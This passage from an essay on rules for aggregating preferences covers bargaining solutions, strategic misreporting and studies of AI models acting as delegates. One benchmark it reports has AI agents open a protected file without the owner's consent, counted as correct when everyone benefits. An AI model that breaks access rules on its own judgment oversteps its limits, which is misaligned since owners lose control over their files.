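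### Deciding before or after the facts are known

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan worth (90, 90, 0) will become available. The parties can wait to find out and then apply their rule, or choose a policy now that covers both cases. The table gives their expected utilities.

| Rule | Wait, then decide | Decide now |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 85, 85, 0 | 85, 85, 0 |
| Equal gains | 62.6, 62.6, 62.6 | 63, 63, 63 |
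| Weighted Nash | 68, 68, 49 | 72, 72, 42 |

Under weighted Nash, the best policy uses the three-party plan if the new plan doesn't appear and gives the new plan an 80% chance if it does. A and B want to decide now, but C wants to wait. Waiting is also wasteful, because a policy chosen now could give A and B 69 each and still leave C with 49.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that few rules avoid such conflicts. If deciding early must give everyone exactly the average of the results from deciding late, the only efficient rules are weighted sums. If deciding early only has to leave nobody worse off than that average, and the rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, an egalitarian rule is also possible. Parties like C can therefore get consistent treatment over time without accepting the sum, as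 long as everyone can agree on what counts as an equal gain.

### A parliament that replaces itself

Rerunning a parliament later is risky if it can vote on its own future membership, because A and B could vote to exclude C. The workshop participants who studied this problem called it ensemble stability. In the LessWrong thread, another participant replied that excluding a minority is almost the same as forming a permanent majority bloc. Under proportional chances voting, excluding a minority also replaces many later draws with one.

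Suppose C expects to win 20 of the next 100 draws. If the parliament first votes on who will control all 100 choices, C has a 20% chance of controlling them all and an 80% chance of controlling none. C's expected utility is the same if the choices are equally important and separable. But once A and B have won, they have no reason to make deals with C, so the three-party plan is much less likely.

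Before anyone knows which of these proposals will come up first, the delegates could promise not to support any of them. The participant who suggested this doubted that everyone would agree, since a delegate that expected a chance to exclude its opponents might prefer to keep that option. A and B together have 80% of the votes, so they are the most likely to refuse.

A merged utility function avoids the problem because no delegates remain to vote. A system that maximises the function also has a reason to give it unchanged to any successor it builds. But passing it on unchanged also preserves any mistake in the original bargain. A rule that runs repeatedly can correct such mistakes, provided that it cannot change the parties' weights.

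### Weights that change from option to option

Parties who expect many decisions may want to adjust the weights for each one, for example by giving less weight to a deliberator whose forecasts are unreliable on a particular subject. Szabo and Modgil (2025) show in *Accounting for Context* that if the weights also differ between options in the same decision, a rule can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if every member does.

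In one example, a firefighting robot can save either insulin that many patients may need, in the left room, or an unconscious person, in the right room. Both moral theories in the example rate the left room higher. Act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, rates the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which normally relies on rules but uses calculated consequences when no rule applies, rates the left room 4 and the right room 3.

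The initial weights are 60% for act utilitarianism and 40% for two-level utilitarianism. The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever its rating depends on difficult calculations. They do this to both theories' weights for the left room and to act utilitarianism's weight for the right room. Two-level utilitarianism keeps its full weight for the right room because its simple rule about saving lives covers that case. They then rescale each room's weights to add up to 1.

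| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Weight of two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Weighted score | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories prefer the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under any method that combines two things. The first is a rule that, with the right weights, lets one theory's higher rating of an option outweigh another theory's lower rating of a different option. The second is an adjustment that can produce whatever weights are needed for each option.

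They don't consider this a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, did as well as or better than men in most departments but had a lower admission rate overall, because they were more likely to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. Both theories' ratings of the left room are equally unreliable, so rescaling the weights cancels the penalty and the robot treats those ratings as fully reliable. If it used the same weights for both rooms, the left room would win by 1 point, whatever the weights. Parties to an agreement have even less reason to accept such a result, because it overrules a preference they all share. They can change the weights between decisions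 but should use the same weights for every option within a decision. They should account for unreliable forecasts by adjusting the utilities instead.

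## How parties could manipulate each rule

Every result so far assumes that the parties' utilities are accurate. This assumption is harmless for moral theories. Rethink Priorities quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that a theory isn't an agent and can't conceal how it ranks the options, so a person who misstated a theory's ranking would only deceive herself. MacAskill and colleagues therefore don't count resistance to strategic voting as an advantage of a voting method. Newberry and Ord say one can avoid the problem by stipulation, just as they stipulate that delegates don't know the real voting rule.

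The same argument seems to work for simulated deliberators, since the parties don't write their own outputs. But a faithful model of someone who shades the truth in negotiations will shade the truth too, and parties have reasons to interfere that theories lack. Four openings remain:

- Deliberators who know the rule can shape their conclusions to suit it.
- Parties can change their values, or bind themselves with commitments, before anyone models them.
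- Parties can split or multiply.
- Parties can add options to the list.

### Why no attractive rule is immune

A rule is strategy-proof if no party can ever get a result it prefers by misrepresenting its preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each voter and select one option without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order, every such rule has at least one of three faults: it is not strategy-proof, the same voter always gets their first choice, or no more than two options can ever win.

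Asking parties for more information than a ranking doesn't prevent manipulation. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived his result about rankings from a more general theorem that allows any kind of strategy, including submitting a full utility function. Under that theorem, only a trivial procedure guarantees that everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

Adding chance allows slightly more strategy-proof rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof rule based on strict rankings is a random draw among procedures of two kinds. Each procedure either lets a single voter's ballot determine the outcome or allows only two fixed options to win. For example, a group could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody could gain by lying, but the group might draw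 two options that everyone dislikes.

Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule must never give any chance to an option that everyone ranks below some other option. The only strategy-proof rules are then random dictatorships, which draw a voter with fixed probabilities and choose that voter's favourite. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% produce the random dictator point. If the rule must also return a lottery that no other lottery beats for everyone, random dictatorship no longer qualifies, and the same voter must decide every time.

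The parties in the example have ties in their rankings and submit utilities, so Gibbard's theorem on lotteries doesn't quite fit them. A theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 does. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2006), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, give a simpler proof. They assume that each voter has one favourite, though other options may tie, and that the rule always chooses an option that is everyone's favourite. Even with full utility functions, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships. (If voters can have several favourites, the position is worse. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to such cases is both efficient and strategy-proof.)

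Dutta and colleagues illustrate the drawback of random dictatorship with 1,000 voters who all have different favourites but share the same second choice. The rule never selects that second choice, even if every voter likes it almost as much as their favourite. Likewise, it would never select the three-party plan for A, B and C. If they make deals before the draw to get that plan, they again have a reason to lie.

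These theorems concern rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. They don't imply that every party can gain by lying in every case, and they don't show how much a party could gain.

### What C would have to claim

The table gives one profitable lie for C under each rule, assuming A and B are honest. The last column uses C's true utilities. In the parliament, A and B deal with each other first and then make C the lowest offer it seems willing to accept.

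| Rule | C's false claim | Honest result for C | Result after lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The three-party plan is worth 81, not 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The three-party plan is worth 60, not 70 | 62.2 | 70 |
| Weighted Nash | No agreement is worth 17.5, not 0 | 56 | 70 |
| Parliament with proportional chances | The three-party plan is worth 26, not 70 | 20 | 53.8 |
| Veto, then weighted sum | The two-party plan is intolerable | 0 | 70 |

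Under the weighted sum, C can gain by raising its rating of the three-party plan above 80, which lifts that plan's total above 64. A can also gain, by understating how much it likes both compromises. If A rates the two-party plan at 50 and the three-party plan at 35, its own plan wins with 50 points, and B and C get nothing. B and C could respond by rating the three-party plan at 100. If A then rated that plan at 0, it would tie with A's own plan at 50 points, and the agreement's tie-breaking rule would decide the outcome.

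Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, a party can gain from the opposite lie. The rule requires the parties' fractions to be equal, so a party that seems harder to satisfy gets more of what it wants. If C reports that the three-party plan gives it 60, the plan appears to give everyone 60, and the rule selects it with certainty. C does better still by reporting 26, because the rule then adds a chance of C's own plan to offset C's apparent dissatisfaction, which raises C's true result to about 77.6. But if C reports 24, the rule drops the three-party plan and mixes the two-party plan with C's own, which leaves C with about 44.

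Neither of these lies changes the outcome under weighted Nash. C can rate the three-party plan anywhere from 25 to 100 and get the same lottery, because changing the rating multiplies C's gain from every lottery between the two compromises by the same factor. If C rates it below 25, C's own plan replaces the three-party plan, and C's result falls from 56 to 20.

Under weighted Nash, C can manipulate the result by misreporting its disagreement point. If C claims that no agreement is worth 17.5 to it, the two-party plan looks worse for C than failure, and C gets the three-party plan for certain. A claim of 99 would give C's own plan a probability of about 97% and leave A and B with less than 2 points each. If the agreement instead set each party's disagreement utility to the utility of its worst plan, no false report by C alone would get it more than 56. A could still gain by rating the three-party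 plan at 40 instead of 60, which would raise A's true result from 64 to about 70 and cut C's to about 34.

In the parliament, C understates how much the three-party plan is worth to it so that A and B will offer the plan with a higher probability. C can get 20 points without a deal. If the plan seems to be worth only 26 points to C, A and B have to offer it with a probability of about 77%, instead of 29%, to match those 20 points.

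Under a veto rule, C has an incentive to add to its list of intolerable outcomes. C can get 70 points by excluding only the two-party plan. It might be tempted to exclude the three-party plan too, because C's own plan would then win if A and B didn't use their vetoes. But C's plan is worth nothing to A and B, and if they veto it, no plan remains.

### When both sides misreport

C's claim of 99 illustrates a general weakness of bargaining rules. Stuart Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a liar who knows the other party's utilities can obtain any plan that both parties prefer to disagreement. The liar claims that every other such plan is worse than disagreement, which leaves only one plan for the rule to select. The honest party ends up barely better off than without a deal and may think that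 it bargained well. If both parties lie this way, they usually get the disagreement outcome.

The problem extends beyond these two solutions. *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, an earlier post by Armstrong, proves that a party can sometimes gain by lying under any rule for two parties that treats them symmetrically and always chooses from the Pareto frontier. The proof uses two situations that can produce identical reports.

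In the first situation, the plans are worth (0, 100), (95, 95), (100, 0), (60, 60) and (55, 55) to the two parties, so the rule chooses (95, 95) if both report honestly. Suppose the second party claims that the plan worth (95, 95) is worth only 40 to it. To make this lie unprofitable, the rule must choose that plan or a lottery between it and (100, 0), because a lottery that included (0, 100) would give the liar more than 95.

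In the other situation, the plans are worth (0, 100), (60, 40), (100, 0), (40, 60) and (55, 55), and honest reporting leads to (55, 55). The first party inflates its ratings so that (60, 40) looks like (95, 40) and (40, 60) looks like (60, 60). The rule receives the same reports as before, so it must make the same choice. That choice is actually worth at least 60 to the first party, which would have got 55 by being honest, so one of the two lies must benefit the party that tells it.

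However, lying by both sides doesn't always lead to disaster. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies two parties who divide a single good using the Nash solution. Everyone knows that both parties want more of the good, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) explains that the model also lets them claim only to be risk-averse or indifferent to risk. Each then does best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other does, and they divide the good equally.

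In the earlier tariff example, the risk-averse country could avoid the penalty for caution by falsely claiming to be indifferent to risk, which would raise its Nash tariff from about 0.33 back to 0.5.

This result depends on barring the parties from claiming to enjoy risk. When Gómez lets them make that claim, they no longer have a single best lie. In one of his examples, the more cautious party gets a third of the goods when reports are honest and half when lies are restricted in this way. Without the restriction, its share can be anything from a quarter to a half. If one party can credibly commit to its report before the other, it decides which of these divisions they reach.

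With several goods, parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered a market in which two people start with equal incomes and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, any division that this market could produce from the parties' true preferences is also an equilibrium when they can lie, meaning that neither could gain by changing only its own lie. If parties expect to lie, the choice between those two rules may therefore matter less than it seems.

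But the result doesn't guarantee that parties will reach one of these market outcomes. Gómez notes that Sobel also found other equilibria, and that researchers could fully describe the outcomes only by restricting which reports were allowed. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the analysis to public goods, which all parties share, just as the parties to an agreement share its goal. With public goods, even two parties can settle on lies that leave both worse off than necessary, unless their preferences satisfy a further condition. A, B and C share one plan that they can't divide or trade piece by piece, so these results give them little reassurance.

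### Changing before the model is made

A party can gain as much by changing its real values before the modelling date as by lying about them. Suppose C knows that the agreement will use the weighted sum and spends the preceding years building its own enthusiasm for the three-party plan. If C really comes to rate that plan at 81, an honest simulation will report the rating that C would otherwise have had to fake. Judged by its original values, C gains 70 points. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, C would have to make itself like the plan less in order to gain.

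If C actually changes its values, this is harder to detect than misreporting them, because the simulated deliberator has nothing to hide. It is also riskier for C, which can't be sure that its values will stop changing once they serve its purpose. Long reflection gives the other parties some protection, since a deliberator who learns that C adopted a value to win an argument may abandon that value, unless C has also frozen its views. An organisation can change its values more easily, by expelling moderates or recruiting members whose sincere views give it an advantage under the rule.

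A party can also gain by making the other side more cautious. Both bargaining solutions give a worse result to a party that is more averse to risk, so one of two parties might spend the years before modelling making the other afraid of gambles.

Commitments can work in the same way. If C took out insurance that made its fallback (no agreement) worth 17.5 points, weighted Nash would give C the three-party plan even though C had made no false claim. Threats instead lower the other parties' fallbacks.

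### When splitting pays

If identical copies share a party's original weight, splitting helps the party only when a rule counts parties instead of weights. For example, if a rule excludes a plan only when two parties object, C could split into two parties with 10% each. Both would object to the two-party plan, and the weighted sum would then choose the three-party plan. Splitting also helps a party if each new copy brings additional weight.

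A party can gain by splitting along a real internal disagreement, even if its total weight stays fixed. Suppose C consists of two equally large groups. On C's scale, the first group rates the three-party plan at 10 and C's own plan at 0, while the second rates them at 130 and 200. The averages are 70 and 100, so C submits its usual ratings if it stays one party. If it splits, each group's ratings are put on their own scale from 0 to 100. The three-party plan then gets 100 from the first group and 65 from the second, which adds 16.5 points to its total instead of 14, so it beats the two-party plan by 64.5 to 64.

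Under unweighted Kalai-Smorodinsky, adding an exact copy of C would change nothing, but adding a similar party that was slightly harder to please would help C. If the new party shared C's preferences except that it rated the three-party plan at 60, the rule would select that plan with certainty, whatever the new party's weight, and C would get 70.

Splitting can also backfire. Newberry and Ord describe someone who gives 90% credence to utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% to egoism. If the person follows the single most credible theory, egoism wins, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. Similarly, if the largest party decided everything, A would lose to B by splitting into two parties with 25% each.

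Even gaining weight can hurt a party. MacAskill and colleagues discuss voting methods that always elect an option if it beats every other option in head-to-head votes. In their example, one such method chooses between four military plans by selecting the one whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Recast as an election, the example has sixteen voters, one of whom ranks the plans *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and *d* wins. If four more voters with that ranking join, *b* wins, although all five prefer *d*. Every method that always elects an option that beats all others head-to-head can produce such a result. Parties could therefore gain by staying away or by hiding some of their support.

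### Plans that nobody is meant to choose

A party could deliberately add a plan that works like the grant-maker's rat study. Suppose C adds a plan worth −100 to A and 0 to both B and C. Nobody would choose this plan, but it doubles the range between A's best and worst options. If the weighted sum uses range normalisation over the available plans, the difference between A's ratings of the two compromises shrinks from 20 points to 10. The three-party plan then beats the two-party plan by 72 to 69, and C gets 70 points without misreporting anything.

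Under weighted Nash, the new plan would matter only if each party's gains were measured from its worst plan. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, C would instead look for a plan that it valued extremely highly and the others could tolerate, because this would raise its greatest possible gain. Under a proportional veto, C would only have to add a trivial variant of its own plan.

Restricting the calculation to plans on the Pareto frontier would exclude the plan C invented to stretch A's scale, but it would also exclude some real bad outcomes that show how much a party has at stake.

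### What the defences cost

The agreement can fix the weights and the list of parties when everyone signs. This stops parties from gaining weight by multiplying or gaining extra vetoes by splitting. But the weights then also stay the same after honest changes, such as when a party doubles in size or a group discovers it no longer has a common view.

Fixing the date of modelling is more complicated. A future date gives the parties time to adjust their values to the agreement. They could instead model themselves as they were before anyone proposed it, when they had no reason to do so. But records from that time may be poor, and people may have sincerely changed since then. If the simulated deliberators receive all the later evidence, they should repeat any change of mind that rested on evidence. They might not repeat a change that came from experience, such as raising a child, if they only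 read about the experience.

Parties can limit the damage from added plans by fixing each party's scale using only the original list, while still allowing new plans to win. This would stop C from stretching A's scale. But a later plan could then be worth far more than 100 to some party, which partly restores the problem of small parties with enormous stakes.

Hiding the rule from the deliberators doesn't reliably prevent misreporting. The weighted sum rewards overstatement and Kalai-Smorodinsky rewards understatement, but the rewards aren't equally large, so they don't necessarily cancel out. For example, if C's deliberator thinks the two rules equally likely, reporting 81 for the three-party plan gives C 70 under the sum and about 55 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, an average of about 63. Honest reporting gives an average of about 31. Secrecy also doesn't stop parties from reading the agreement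 and changing their values beforehand. And like the ignorance device in the parliament, it leaves the deliberators less well informed than they were supposed to be.

The agreement could also take full utility functions from the deliberators instead of votes. This removes tactics such as abandoning a favourite that can't win, but Hylland's theorem still applies if the deliberators write the functions themselves. To prevent misreporting, a program would have to work out each party's utilities from how its model reasons and chooses, rather than from its answers when asked. In *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, Armstrong considers uncovering the other side's true utilities one of the obvious remedies. Simulation may make this more practical than it is between people.

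The program would still be difficult to get right. An error of 11 points in C's rating of the three-party plan is enough to reverse the result of the weighted sum, so whoever designs the program has considerable power over the outcome. The parties would also have to trust a measurement they couldn't easily check against their own judgment, particularly if it contradicted what their deliberators said.

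Armstrong also suggests hiding one's own utilities and bargaining with many parties at once, both of which make it harder to design a profitable lie. An agreement could let the deliberators exchange arguments but keep their ratings secret until all had finished. C's boldest lie under Kalai-Smorodinsky would then be dangerous, because reporting 26 gains C about 15 points, reporting 24 loses C about 18, and C couldn't know where the threshold was. A cautious understatement would be much safer. Secrecy would also make it harder for honest deliberators to find compromises, because they would be proposing plans without knowing how much the others valued them.

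## What the rules choose when they are tried

Most arguments for and against these rules rely on examples designed to make a point. A few researchers have instead asked people to judge compromises, applied several rules to the same moral views, or had AI models deliberate on people's behalf.

### Asking people for the best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three equally large groups and three proposals, and participants picked the best compromise. The proposals made medical visits cheaper, shortened waiting or travel times, or added years of life. One question offered these savings per visit:

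| Proposal | Saving for each group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum selects the second proposal and the Nash product selects the third. This resembles the choice between the two-party and three-party plans, except that the groups have equal weight.

Without charts, 116 of 216 answers to questions like this matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and 63 matched neither. When participants saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers matched the product. One type of chart showed each proposal as an area equal to its sum, which should have helped the sum, but most people still chose the product's proposal.

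The answers without charts are noisy. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers chose it, compared with about 44 expected from guessing. With charts, the number rose to between 85 and 100, so those results are probably more reliable.

Participants also preferred the product to two rules that put more emphasis on equality: maximin, and the sum minus a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. In earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, people preferred a larger total to a better result for the worst-off. Most people therefore seem to want something between the sum and maximin.

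However, the study doesn't show that people reject adding utilities. Its numbers are dollars, minutes, days and years, and someone may think that the first $51 saved matters more than the next $50. If the value of a saving is its square root, the values add up to about 21.1 for the second proposal and 21.4 for the third, so adding also selects the third. In the example with A, B and C, the utilities already include any such effect, because they come from the gambles each party would accept. People who chose the third proposal might therefore still accept the two-party plan.

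Participants also didn't belong to any of the groups they were judging. In the experiment by Heitzig and colleagues, people whose interests usually matched the majority's were more likely to choose majority voting. A and B might likewise favor the product in a survey but oppose it in an agreement where they would each lose 16 points. The study with outside participants also didn't offer lotteries or vary group sizes, so it provides no direct evidence about the weighted Nash solution.

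How often the choice of rule matters depends on the values being combined. When Moore and colleagues drew outcomes at random from 1 to 101, the sum and the product gave different results in about 17% of cases. When they allowed only the values 1, 51 and 101, this fell to 0.8%. They also tried both rules on existing collections of moral dilemmas. The results differed in about 1.5% of cases in a collection that lists values for and against everyday actions, and in 0.7% of cases in one about self-driving cars. Low rates are more reassuring for a system that makes thousands of small decisions than for parties making one choice about everything.

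Moore and colleagues gave the same questions to language models now long out of date. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the two rules agreed and the outcomes came from the coarser set, GPT-4 usually did no better than chance, so it probably wasn't applying either rule consistently.

Later studies have tested newer models on related tasks. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models divided goods differently from people, mainly in how they treated equitability, where everyone values their own share equally. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) grades 15 more recent models by the outcomes of their choices in simple games, and the grades can depend on the rule. In the game of chicken, an outcome where one player gives way often scores as high under the sum as one where both cooperate, while the product and maximin accept only mutual cooperation.

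### The same parliament under different rules

*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) introduces software that lets users fill a parliament with moral worldviews, choose a rule and see how that rule would divide a budget among charitable projects.

Rethink Priorities describes each worldview by its attitude to risk and by importance scores, from 0 to 1, for different kinds of beneficiaries, present and future individuals, creating good, preventing harm, pleasure, flourishing and justice. For example, the Kantian worldview gives humans full weight and other animals none, and it values justice but not pleasure.

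Each of the 19 imaginary projects has a size, a breakdown of where its benefits go, and probabilities of failing, backfiring or succeeding unusually well. The software combines these with a worldview's scores to calculate the project's utility. Suppose 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. If only the beneficiaries mattered, the Kantian worldview would count 90% of the benefits, and a worldview that scored humans at 1 and birds and mammals at 0.2 would count 92%.

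All the worldviews use the same project sizes and range of importance scores, which in effect puts their utilities on one scale. Whoever sets the scores therefore also decides how one worldview's concerns compare with another's.

Rethink Priorities tested what the rules would recommend for a real community by modelling a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. About 67% of respondents identified as utilitarians, 12% as other consequentialists, 8% as virtue ethicists and 3.5% as deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rules. Utilitarians received two thirds of the seats. The parliament chose among nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

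| Rule | What received funding |
|---|---|
| The worldview with the most seats decides | Mainly preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness (a weighted sum) | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard health projects |
| Nash bargaining | The widest mix, along with separate spending |
| Each worldview spends its own share | Almost the same as Nash bargaining |

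Some of these differences come from the settings. Ranked choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place rankings. The software applies it to single projects, so it cannot split the money. Nash bargaining resembles separate spending because separate spending is its disagreement point here, which leaves few deals to make. By default, each project's value grows with the square root of its funding, so dividing the money among four equally good projects is worth twice as much as giving it all to one. But Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without diminishing returns.

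The approval threshold can also decide whether C gets anything. According to Rethink Priorities, delegates in the software approve any option that gives them at least 80% of the most they could get. With that threshold, A and B would approve the two-party plan and nobody would approve the three-party plan, so C would get nothing. In the earlier example, the threshold was 50 and the three-party plan won.

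The rules also react differently to new information. One imaginary project, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns for laws against threats to human survival. In a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally, it initially did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the project's possible benefits ten times as large, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. A worldview that values only people alive today places no extra value on a larger future, so the change doesn't affect its approval.

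These results are better evidence about the rules than about which charities deserve money. Rethink Priorities chose the default project sizes partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order, and its staff found it hard to agree on many of the scores. The survey also asked people which moral view they identified with most, and their answers don't show how they divide their confidence among several views.

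The software also leaves out some kinds of bargains, such as two worldviews betting part of their budgets on how soon AI will advance. Rethink Priorities suspects that such bets would be among the most common deals in real moral bargaining. If delegates could make them, Nash bargaining might differ more from separate spending.

### AI models as delegates

The survey and the software involve no deliberation, but four other projects use language models to simulate at least part of one. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents join debates while their users are away. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), agents relied on the speeches and votes of the 138 Swiss lawmakers they represented. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that discussed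 how to divide an AI safety budget. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used one model instead of separate delegates and asked it to imagine a negotiation between everyone affected, a method known as virtual bargaining.

| Project | Delegate's output | How the outputs are combined | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | An opinion and a ranking of proposed joint statements | The Schulze voting method | Variety of opinions, quality of the winning statement, users' corrections |
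| Lawmaker agents | A position and ratings of draft statements | The highest average rating wins | The share of a party's factions that a statement satisfies |
| Budget discussions | Messages to the other agents | Another model drafts the budget | Each delegate's influence, people's satisfaction |
| Virtual bargaining | No separate outputs | One model judges what would benefit everyone | Agreement with the researchers' answers |

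The Schulze method compares statements head to head, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If there isn't one, the method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest victory. For A, B and C, it would choose A's plan and leave B and C with nothing. A's plan ties with the three-party plan, but it beats the two-party plan by 50 to 30, and the two-party plan beats the three-party plan by 80 to 20. This gives A's plan a chain of victories over the three-party plan, and no other plan has a chain of victories over A's.

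Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten debates. Two AI judges decided whether each method's statement represented the agents better than one that a single model wrote from all the opinions. Habermolt's statements won 62% of the clear comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. But they were vague, scoring only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about how well its statements represented the agents, with win rates of 26% and 87%.

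Applying a different ranking formula to the same Habermolt rankings changed the results only slightly, to 57% and 88%. The way the candidate statements were written therefore seems to have mattered more than the formula. This differs from the Moral Parliament Tool's results, perhaps because vague statements let everyone agree without giving anything up. Anthis and colleagues had the same problem in 1,000 simulated discussions that produced written policies. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

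The lawmaker study takes an ordinary average of its agents' ratings, which can favour large factions. In each of five rounds, a model wrote four draft statements for a party, and the draft with the highest average rating went forward with the agents' comments. Gudiño-Rosero then measured success by a standard that counted every faction equally. For example, if a party had factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, a statement that satisfied only the two largest would cover nine of the thirteen lawmakers but only half the factions.

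By this measure, the statements clearly covered more factions than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 comparisons. But press releases are often written to persuade voters and show unity, whereas the drafting model had received several rounds of feedback from the same agents that judged the result.

Virtual bargaining leaves the aggregation rule largely up to the model. Levine and colleagues suggest that the ideal agreement could be the one with the largest Nash product, but their prompt doesn't make the model calculate it. The model simulates a negotiation and looks for the solution with the greatest mutual benefit.

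The test covered 240 situations an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models that only applied rules often got those cases wrong. Virtual bargaining was almost always right but produced the most text, which makes it slower and more expensive. When models could choose between the two methods, they produced less text than with virtual bargaining alone and got more of those cases right than with rules alone.

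The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, basing them on the same ideal that virtual bargaining tries to approximate. The hard cases also don't involve a conflict like the one between A, B and C. If everyone gains from breaking a rule, the sum, the product and a vote all lead to breaking it. The experiment therefore shows that models can identify a shared benefit when a prompt tells them to look for one, but not how they would divide gains between parties who want different things.

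### Whether delegates represent people accurately

A delegate may express the underlying model's opinions instead of the person's. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer user profiles wrote slightly more similar opinions, so more information about a user didn't help. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and variety is an imperfect sign of accuracy.

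Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted opinions through an agent hosted by Habermolt revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked. In an agreement, a lack of complaints shouldn't count as evidence that a simulation is accurate.

The agents' accuracy can also differ between parties. Gudiño-Rosero compared the lawmaker agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for the Centre party and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Yet the Centre party's statements did better than the press releases on nine projects out of ten, one of the best results in that comparison. So a statement can satisfy agents that represent their lawmakers' views poorly.

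An earlier experiment in the same thesis used much older models to predict which policies Brazilians would choose, and the predictions were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives. If models represent some parties less accurately than others, equal weights won't give the parties equal influence.

### How delegates gain influence

Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions among five agents that represented simulated people. In each round, every agent sent one message, and then a separate model revised the budget. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what the person it represented wanted. For example, someone who wanted to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four priorities but got 25% for each would have a match of 80%, because a fifth of the money went to different priorities than they wanted.

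Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Telling them to exaggerate the numbers was less effective than telling them to be honest. Speaking later also helped, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models. Instructions to use logical arguments instead of personal stories made no significant difference.

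Equal speaking turns therefore didn't guarantee equal influence. If A, B and C used a similar discussion, their agreed weights might matter less than their choice of model and instructions. They could reduce this effect by standardising both, but a party that cares more about an issue may have good reason to argue more forcefully.

In a separate study, 746 people compared three ways of setting a budget. They rated joining the discussion with AI agents at 7.6 out of 10, having an agent represent them at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI system at 6.1. They considered the first two about equally fair. Participants whose agents were less cooperative had a stronger preference for being represented than others did, and one person whose agent gave in too easily complained that it was "steamrolled". The other people in these discussions were simulated, so the ratings don't show whether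 real opponents would accept the result.

Group discussion may also change what models consider right. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that judged moral dilemmas alone with models that discussed them in pairs or groups of three. When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, models were more willing to accept the harm for a greater benefit after discussion. Discussion had no significant effect on judgments of less personal dilemmas. A shared change of view may come from the discussion format rather than from better arguments, which is a reason to record each deliberator's conclusion both before and after the group discussion.

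### Deliberators far more capable than present models

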